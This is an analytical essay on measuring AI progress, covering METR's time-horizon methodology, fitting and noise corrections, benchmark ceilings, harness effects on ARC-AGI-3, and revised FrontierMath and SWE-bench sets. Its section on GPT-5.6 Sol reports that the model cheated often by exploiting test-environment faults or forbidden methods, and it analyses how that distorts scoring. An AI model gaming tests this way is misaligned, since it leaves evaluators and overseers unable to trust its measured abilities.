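Changing the tasks shortens the doubling time by 22 days on Vivaria and by 17 on Inspect. Changing the software shortens it by about ten days with the old tasks and five with the new ones. The tasks therefore account for most of the change, as METR concluded, though the software may have contributed. These figures are rough because METR gives the horizons on the new tasks in whole minutes. Rounding GPT-4o's horizon could by itself move the doubling time by two or three days, and chance differences between runs could move it further.

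METR also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on both platforms with the old tasks. Across all five models, the average horizon was 6% lower on Inspect than on Vivaria, a difference well within what chance could produce. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including the prompts. For a strong model, a few extra successes can raise the horizon by a third. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect, though the difference in its task scores was not statistically significant.

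METR found no sign that moving from Vivaria to Inspect had broken particular tasks. Only three tasks showed a significant difference between the platforms, and these differences did not look systematic. More tasks scored higher on Vivaria (51) than on Inspect (31), probably because of GPT-4o and o3.

The first GPT-4 version's 35% drop can't have come from Inspect, because METR tested that version with the new tasks on Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it. The drop must come from the new tasks or from chance.

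METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural result of updating the suite without rigid rules for choosing tasks. It considers the new suite better overall and worth the small change in what the suite measures.

On this reading, the doubling times of 165 and 131 days measure somewhat different things. METR repaired faulty tasks, which makes the estimate more accurate, but it also added tasks of a different kind, which changes what is being measured. Because it did both at once, its figures don't separate the two effects. Running the same models on the repaired old tasks alone would show how much of the change came from correcting errors.

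### How far errors in human times affect the trend

The altered tasks include 26 with a new estimate of human time, which can change a model's horizon even if the model passes and fails the same tasks. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times affects the horizons. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may rest on a few successful attempts or on an estimate. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

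METR's averages also leave out failed attempts. In the original data, only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST tasks succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the average successful time makes a task look shorter than it is. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 moved the doubling time since 2023 by twice as much. The choice of tasks has therefore mattered more for the recent trend than the uncertainty in human times that ErnestScribbler could test.

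ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, an error that would change the slope. The measured times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those for easier tasks. If, for example, each doubling of a task's true length added only 0.9 doublings to its measured length, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of 118.

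### Longer and more open-ended tasks in TH2

When METR released TH1.1, the newest models already failed relatively few of its tasks, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less.

Kinniment and colleagues published the next version, TH2, with their November 2026 capability update. Its longer tasks depend even more on good estimates of human time, because repeatedly timing skilled people on work that takes days or weeks is expensive. The update also includes a separate index, MCI, with its own statistical model, so a trend in MCI is not interchangeable with a doubling time for the horizon.

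METR also tested work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

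Those results show how much the mix of tasks could matter if a single horizon covered both kinds of work. Suppose a model passes 80% of day-long tasks with checkable answers and none of those that call for judgement. Its success rate at that length is 72% if judgement tasks make up a tenth of the suite's day-long tasks, and 48% if they make up four tenths. At 48%, the model's 50% horizon would probably be less than a day. Raising the share of judgement tasks from one version of the suite to the next could therefore make progress seem to stop, even if models were still improving at everything else.

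The average difference in horizon for models tested on both suites would not be enough to join TH1.1 to TH2. For the seven models above, the average difference between TH1 and TH1.1 was close to zero, yet the trend since 2023 became a quarter steeper. Strong models tested on both suites would help to reveal such a change in slope, but their TH1.1 horizons are the least reliable, so the link between the suites is weakest for the models that the longer tasks affect most.

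TH1.1 raised the 2025 models' time horizons by about 0.3 doublings. If TH2 overstated the newest models' time horizons by 0.3 doublings, a trend fitted to one year of data, with the switch to TH2 in the middle, would show a doubling time of 82 days when the true figure was 91.

Comparisons across versions can also go wrong when people attribute a figure to the wrong version. Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's figure was seven months. Four months is closer to the TH1.1 estimate for models since 2023. If a later suite also gave four months, a reader who started from the wrong figure would see no change instead of a drop from seven months to four. A fair comparison would use the same models and date range on both suites.

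## What goes wrong when the newest models reach the limit of the test?

The newest models are usually the strongest, so the last points on a capability chart tend to come from the models the test measures worst. No task in METR's TH1.1 suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. By spring 2026, the best models had reached that range.

A ceiling can distort a trend in either direction. Percentage scores flatten as they approach 100%, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. A fitted time horizon has no upper limit, but when it nears the length of the test's longest tasks, it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and can come out too high.

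### Scores that flatten and horizons that don't

Suppose a model family improves steadily, so that the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by one unit every six months.

| Month | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 6 | 73% | 23 |
| 12 | 88% | 15 |
| 18 | 95% | 7 |
| 24 | 98% | 3 |
| 30 | 99% | 1 |

Progress seems to almost stop after two years, although from month 12 the share of wrong answers keeps falling by 60% or slightly more every six months. Plotting the log-odds instead of the score would straighten the line, but it would also magnify small errors. On a benchmark of 500 questions, only five more correct answers raise a score from 98% to 99%, which adds as much on the log-odds scale as going from 50% to 67%. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a perfect model scores 98%, and changing the scale can't reveal progress beyond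 that.

METR's horizon avoids the flattening because the fitted curve converts success rates into task lengths. But a large change in the horizon can depend on very few tasks. With a β of 0.6, roughly the value for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises the expected success rate by about ten percentage points on tasks of eight, 16 or 30 hours. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the doubling corresponds to about three more successes among them, plus a few among the shorter tasks.

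Repeating runs doesn't help much, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Six attempts at each of 31 long tasks therefore provide far less evidence than 186 separate tasks would.

Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit. Its interval therefore extends 2.5 doublings above the 12-hour estimate but only 1.3 below it.

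### The correction of 3 March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting software chose the horizon h and steepness β by weighing how probable they made the observed results against a penalty proportional to β². The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but METR had not meant it to affect the horizons.

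Rearranging METR's formula shows why a flatter curve moves the horizon. If a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t, then

h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

A flatter curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it pivots near the middle of the tasks. If the pivot is at one hour, a strong model that passes 90% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 9 hours when β is 1 and 11.5 hours when β is 0.9. For a weak model that passes 10% of them, the same change lowers the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. Flattening both curves by a tenth therefore puts 11% more doublings between the two models and makes the trend 11% steeper.

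In METR's data, removing the penalty mainly affected the recent 50% horizons, which fell by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the January rate of 89 days per doubling.

### How firm are Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours?

After the correction, Barry examined other choices in the fitting for METR, mainly using Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. In one test, Barry counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

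The original estimates imply a β of about 0.6, and the altered estimates imply a β of about 0.95. The table gives the success rates that these two curves predict.

| Task length | Original results (12-hour horizon) | Short tasks all passed (9-hour horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

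Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's fitting method is very sensitive to such failures. It scores each result by the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to it, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% carries ten times the penalty of a failure on a task with even odds. The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the curve, which lowers the predictions for easy tasks. Because one β sets the slope of the whole curve, flattening also raises the predictions for the longest tasks, and there are too few of those to offset the effect. When the failures on short tasks are removed, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Barry found a substantial drop in the 50% time horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the end of the suite.

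The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few research problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had passed four of them in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed three of the four every time and the other 86% of the time.

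A jump on public tasks could mean that the model had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The four problems all involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 does particularly well in other tests too. Barry therefore thought the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can move a horizon. Even if the extra successes are genuine, they reflect strength in one kind of work, and a suite with fewer optimisation problems would have shown less progress between the two models.

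Barry also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the success rates. Some used a different S-shaped curve, some made the fit less sensitive to surprising failures, and some, such as local regression, assumed no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, the largest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the smallest, and the largest 80% horizon was about twice the smallest. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

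Barry compared these methods by leaving out a family of tasks, fitting each method to the rest, and predicting the results on the family left out. A version of METR's curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Fithian confirmed this, finding that the shared steepness did better than separate ones on 11 of 12 measures. The curve with shared steepness puts Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours. This is good evidence that 12 hours is too high, though predicting held-out tasks tests the curve only within the range of the suite.

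### Errors in the lengths of long tasks

Barry's methods still treat each task's length as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of and three times the task's true length. When METR has to estimate a task's length without a successful human attempt, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

Random errors of this size make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that take eight hours and six that take 16, and one estimate in five is twice the true length. Six of the eight-hour tasks would then be listed at 16 hours, alongside about five that really take that long. A model that can do eight-hour tasks but not 16-hour ones would pass about half the tasks listed at 16 hours.

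This bias mainly affects the strongest models, since weaker ones fail these tasks whatever length METR assigns to them. It therefore changes the slope of the trend.

As a simple check, Barry reduced every listed task length above eight hours to eight hours. Recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of a few task lengths can't explain all of the long horizons. The check doesn't correct errors in shorter tasks, such as a two-hour task listed as six hours.

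The other check used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), a method for estimating how measurement noise has biased a result. Nobody can remove the noise from METR's task lengths, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. Barry randomly altered the lengths 200 times at each of several noise levels and refitted the horizons each time. If λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of what the data already contain, the average result roughly follows

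h(λ) = h(0) × e^(kλ)

Here h(0) is the usual estimate, and setting λ to −1 extrapolates to a task suite with no noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the fitted horizon by about 57%. Removing the noise therefore divides the estimate by 1.57, which reduces it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours for four of the curves.

| Curve | Usual estimate | Adjusted for noise | Adjusted, private tasks only |
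|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| METR's curve, never above 99.5% success | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| METR's curve, same steepness for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The adjusted values are much closer together than the usual ones, but this doesn't make them accurate. SIMEX extrapolates a relationship beyond the range of the data, and the simulated effect of the added noise ranged from no change to a 150% rise. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

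Barry concluded that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within METR's wide intervals and that task selection remains the largest source of uncertainty. Both points seem right, but staying within the intervals is less reassuring for someone estimating a trend. Most of the alternatives lower the newest values and leave older ones nearly unchanged, so they can change the recent slope a great deal without taking any model outside its interval.

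The doubling time between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the estimate used for Opus 4.6. According to Lee, METR's estimate doubled from about six hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two months later. If GPT-5.2 stays at six hours, a value of 9 hours for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, and the private-task value of 7 hours 11 minutes gives 7.7 months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but such steps contributed to the impression in early 2026 that progress was accelerating.

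### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and reported the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. A lower bound is a reasonable way to present a result at the limit of the test suite, but it leaves open whether Mythos Preview was slightly better than Opus 4.6 or several times better.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, added a problem with scoring. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The prompts and the wording of the tasks may also affect how often this happens. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

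| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, so it probably understates Sol's ability. Counting them as successes gives credit for work that the model didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time human work, while the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

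Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes almost 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 89 days per doubling. Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the lowest figure implies no progress between February and June, while the middle one implies a doubling about every seven or eight weeks.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This is sensible for assessing the risk from one model. But an analyst who uses the trend to decide which value is plausible can't then use that value as evidence that the trend has continued.

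### How should a trend fit treat these points?

The worst choice is to enter a limit as if it were a measurement. Suppose five models come out four months apart, with true horizons of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours, and an analyst records everything above 16 hours as 16. A line fitted to the logarithms of the recorded values gives a doubling time of 6.4 months instead of 4, and the series seems to level off at the end.

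A censored regression handles such points better. For a model with a measured horizon, it uses the distance from the trend line in the ordinary way. For a model known only to be above a limit L, it uses the probability of exceeding that limit:

P(log₂ h > L) = Φ((a + b × (release date) − L)/s)

Here L is on the base-2 logarithmic scale, s is the typical scatter of models around the line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line passes well above the limit, this probability is close to 1 and the point hardly affects the fit. If the line passes below it, the probability is small and the fit moves the line up.

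A lower bound can count against slow progress but can't distinguish between faster rates. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours and a model released three months later has a horizon of at least 16 hours, the doubling time is at most about seven months, but two months fits as well as four. This reasoning also requires the lower bound to be reliable. A value of "at least 16 hours" still comes from the same tasks and the same curve, so if those overstate strong models' horizons, the true value could be below 16 hours.

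Weighting each point by its precision keeps the estimates in the fit but reduces the influence of uncertain ones. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the point's standard error. On the logarithmic scale, METR's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.54 doublings for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.95 for Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 gets about a third of the weight of Opus 4.5.

Weighting works less well for Sol. Counting its cheating as failure gives an estimate of 11.3 hours instead of 71. The lower estimate has a narrower interval, so it gets more than ten times the weight, although METR trusts neither figure. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and for Sol's 71-hour estimate extend much further above the estimate than below it, which a single standard error can't represent. METR's intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of curve and from noise in the task lengths. Even with perfect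 intervals, weighting would give older models more influence, so the trend would be slow to reflect a real change.

METR calculates each model's confidence interval separately, by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data. To estimate the uncertainty in a trend, an analyst could use the same random draw of tasks for every model, refit the trend line for each draw and measure the spread of the slopes. This would account for luck in the choice of tasks, which affects neighbouring models together. It would not correct a bias that grows as models approach the limit of the task suite.

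The rule for leaving out unreliable points can affect the trend. Dropping every estimate above 16 hours removes models that were overestimated but keeps equally strong models that were underestimated. The remaining points near the limit are then too low on average, which flattens the trend. METR's policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind may have a similar effect if the strongest models are the hardest to measure. It is safer to cut the series off by date, leaving out the first model that reaches the limit and everything after it. This loses the most recent months, as stopping a moving average early does, so the result describes the rate only up to the cutoff.

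For TH1.1, that probably means fitting the main trend to models before Mythos Preview, then checking whether the later lower bounds are compatible with it. Opus 4.6 can stay in if the analyst also reports the slope with that model's horizon set to seven or eight hours.

The 80% horizon is a useful second check because, for Opus 4.6, it is a little over an hour, well within the range of the tasks. Fitting a different curve can still double the estimate, and noise in the task lengths biases it downwards. But Barry found that this bias is consistent across models, and an error shared by all models has little effect on the slope of the trend. Another option is to plot success on tasks of a fixed length, such as four hours, against release date, as Fithian does. This avoids extrapolation if the chosen length is close to those of the available tasks, though the success rate will eventually flatten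 too.

### What longer tasks can fix

TH2's longer tasks should help to bracket models for which TH1.1 had few tasks left that were difficult enough. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of METR's November update. According to that account, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time of about 110 days falls between the TH1.1 figures of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023.

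A working week is about 40 hours, but comparing it with Opus 4.6's old value carries the earlier uncertainty into the new series. The increase to 40 hours is 1.7 doublings from 12 hours, or 2.4 from the noise-adjusted 7.6 hours. Running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on TH2 would avoid this problem and could replace the lower bound for Mythos Preview with an estimate. Longer tasks would not settle how to score Sol's runs that involve cheating.

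The scale is also uncertain for the new tasks. Fithian warns that difficulty for AI may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours. If 60-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will rise quickly through that range, as they may have done between two and 30 minutes. Noise in task lengths could also bias the top of the new suite, as it did the top of the old one. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, suggests that the larger suite has not ended the problem.

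## How far do harnesses and revised benchmarks move the latest scores?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests for AI, published two headline scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The 37-point difference is larger than the previous official record on the test, 30.2%. A longer or harder test would not remove a gap like this, because it comes from the harness.

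### What a harness controls

The tools in a harness determine what a model can do besides writing text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a separate trial in which Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move.

Performance on long tasks depends heavily on how the harness manages context, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a game or programming job exceeds that limit, the harness can delete the oldest text or have the model summarise it (compaction). The harness can also keep or discard the private reasoning that the model writes before each reply.

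Some harnesses retry failed requests, or ask for several possible actions and carry out only the best. The token budget limits how much the model can write before it has to submit an answer. Prompts also differ. On FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI gave Astra instructions similar to those in its coding product, Codex, such as to follow a project's conventions and avoid creating needless test files. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that it did not optimise this prompt for the test, but it lists the prompt only for Astra's scores.

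### Two harnesses, one model

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a completed level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last two make up 60% of the score.

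Under these rules, a model scores better if it remembers how a game works. Relearning the game takes extra actions, and squaring the ratio makes the resulting loss of score larger. ARC Prize also stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that keeps forgetting may never reach the levels that count most.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to itself in its visible replies, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction in long games. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

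| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline scores are the best in each column, so they come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra did far better on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

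The differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little, because all six scores are close to the ceiling and ARC Prize uses a single run for each score. Taking the best of six scores also gives a model a slight advantage over one with a single score. Claude Opus 5, the previous record holder, had only one published ARC-AGI-3 score, at high effort, because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

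### The rise since March, calculated both ways

The best model scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The table shows the rise to Astra's headline results from that score and from two later ones.

| Starting score | Rise to Astra on Standard | Rise to Astra on Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March, 0.5% | 62.2 points | 99.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | 54.9 points | 92.1 points |
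| Claude Opus 5 in July, 30.2% | 32.5 points | 69.7 points |

All the starting scores come from ARC Prize's minimal setup, so only the middle column compares scores from the same setup. The false part of the rise is about the same size in every row, but it is a larger share of the rise over a short period. Changing the harness multiplies the rise by 1.6 when measured from March, and by more than 2 when measured from Opus 5, which ARC Prize tested 41 days before Astra's launch.

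Astra's results at high effort are more comparable with those of Opus 5, which used the same setting. With the Standard harness, the score rose 24.6 points, from 30.2% for Opus 5 to 54.8% for Astra. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 45.1 points, so the change of harness accounted for almost two thirds of the apparent progress. However, "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in two companies' models.

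OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the comparison with Sol spread widely without that caveat, including in TNW's own coverage.

The starting score has also changed. In March, The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then the leader, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's April edition of the paper lists 0.40% and 0.50%, respectively. The revision hardly affects the rise in points, but it changes the ratio. Astra's Standard score is about 170 times the best score in March's edition and 125 times the best in April's. Ratios are best avoided when the starting score is so close to zero.

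A fair calculation on the Provider Adapter would need an older model's score on the same harness and games, but ARC Prize's launch post doesn't give one. The nearest substitute comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize's official scores come from the Semi-Private set of 55 other games, which it shows only to the companies whose models it tests.

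If the two settings had improved Sol's official 7.8% by the same factor, it would have scored about 22%, and the rise to Astra would be 77 points. That is between the 55 points on the Standard harness and the 92 in the mixed comparison. The estimate is rough, partly because it is unclear which of the two sets of games is harder. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. Sol's two scores with the official harness fit the April description.

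### Should the harness stay the same?

ARC Prize wants its test to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of people who build software for it. In early trials, it took harnesses that researchers had built around three public games and tried them on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The strategies that people had built into the software worked in some games but not in others.

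ARC Prize also built a harness containing as much human knowledge of the games as possible. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the harness scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the best models were still below 1% on the official test. A series that used the best score from any harness would have been close to 100% within weeks of the test's release.

A fixed harness can also become outdated as models change. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and its products work the same way. Under the official harness, Sol instead had to interpret the game again before every move. It also lost its earliest moves once the text passed 175,000 characters. If new models rely more on features such as retained reasoning than old ones did, an unchanged harness will hold them back more and understate progress.

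Using one interface for every model doesn't ensure equal treatment either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, part of the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Opus 5's 30.2% may also have come from software. The headline's claim is also doubtful, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the Semi-Private ones.

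François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, suggested a compromise. He rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every user of a company's API, the interface developers use to access its models. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between providers but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. His approach excludes the Duke harness and allows retained reasoning. The boundary is less clear for a generally useful feature that a company improved while watching its score on a particular test.

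Whether to hold the harness fixed should depend on the question. A fixed harness suits someone who wants to know how much models have improved under given conditions. Someone deciding how to prepare for AI's effects needs to know what current models can do with a good harness, even if a better harness accounts for much of the gain. Software improvements do let people do more with AI, but a series that includes them doesn't measure progress in models alone.

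The two approaches can show very different trends over the same months. NVIDIA reported in August that its agent system had raised Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 100%. NVIDIA used the public games, so its result isn't comparable with Astra's official score. But if Opus 5 could do nearly as well on the Semi-Private games, a best-harness series would have almost no room to show progress from Opus 5 to Astra, while the Standard series shows the score doubling.

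A series that starts with a fixed harness and later switches to the best available one measures neither progress under constant conditions nor the best performance achievable at each date. At the switch, the change in score combines the effect of the new harness with any gain from the newest model, which creates a false step even when every score is correct for its own conditions. Subtracting a constant offset won't fix this, because the same change of harness can help one model much more than another.

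ARC Prize now plans to report both results for each model and label the harness. Keeping them as separate series avoids the false step.

### METR found little difference

Changing the harness doesn't always affect scores so much. In February, METR (2026) compared its own harnesses with two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Many people had suspected that METR underestimated models by not using these products.

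METR mainly uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals to select the best one. Of the two products compared with these harnesses, Codex is also a simple loop, but has a better file editor, while Claude Code lets the model start helpers to search files or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses and encourage the model to keep a to-do list.

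METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with each company's product, using the new task suite. It then drew many random samples from the data and checked which harness gave the longer horizon in each.

| Model | METR's harness | Company's product | Samples in which the product did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

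For Opus 4.5, the comparison was almost exactly even. For GPT-5, METR's harness did better in about 85% of the samples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Claude Code's success rate had not clearly levelled off within its original budget of eight million tokens, so it might have needed more. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. METR also checked runs in which the products had done much worse than its own harnesses. Some correct answers had failed only because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

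These results are good evidence that METR had not missed a very large gain for these two models, but they don't rule out a smaller effect from the harness. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so each product was compared with the harness that seemed to suit its model. METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect also changed horizons little on average but more for some models.

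A difference that matters little for one model's score can still change a recent trend. METR thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit Codex better, was unlikely to have more than twice the horizon of ordinary GPT-5. A doubling would equal about three months of progress at the January rate.

The results probably differ from those on ARC-AGI-3 because the two organisations made different comparisons. METR compared harnesses that were all designed for long, practical work. ARC Prize compared a harness that kept the model's reasoning with one that discarded it, on games that reward players for remembering what they have learned. Products like Claude Code also normally have a user who checks the work. METR's tests had no user, and GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering to do more.

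### Corrected questions on FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Changing the questions can create a false step in a trend even if the harness stays the same. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, with a corrected set of 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Strong models lose the most points when an answer key marks correct solutions as wrong. Suppose that seven of the 50 problems had wrong answers, and that a model solved 40 of the other 43. Removing the seven would raise its score from 80% to 93%. A weak model that solved four would go only from 8% to 9%. It is therefore fairly safe to compare an early score near zero with a new score on the revised benchmark. The comparison is most misleading when the version changes between two strong models, because two equally good models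 would appear 13 points apart in this example.

Several recent models have scores on the new version, so they can be compared without the old one. OpenAI's launch table gives 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Every score except Sol's matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41, so OpenAI may have used slightly fewer than 43 problems.

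With so few problems, each is worth more than two points. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's page listed Fable 5.1's score as 87.8%, 78% and 83% at different times. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 ranged from about 10 to 20 points, depending on the version of the page. OpenAI told Fortune that scores on most evaluations vary by a few points with the harness, the run and the exact version of the model.

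SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real software bugs, using automatic tests to check their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, concentrating on those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

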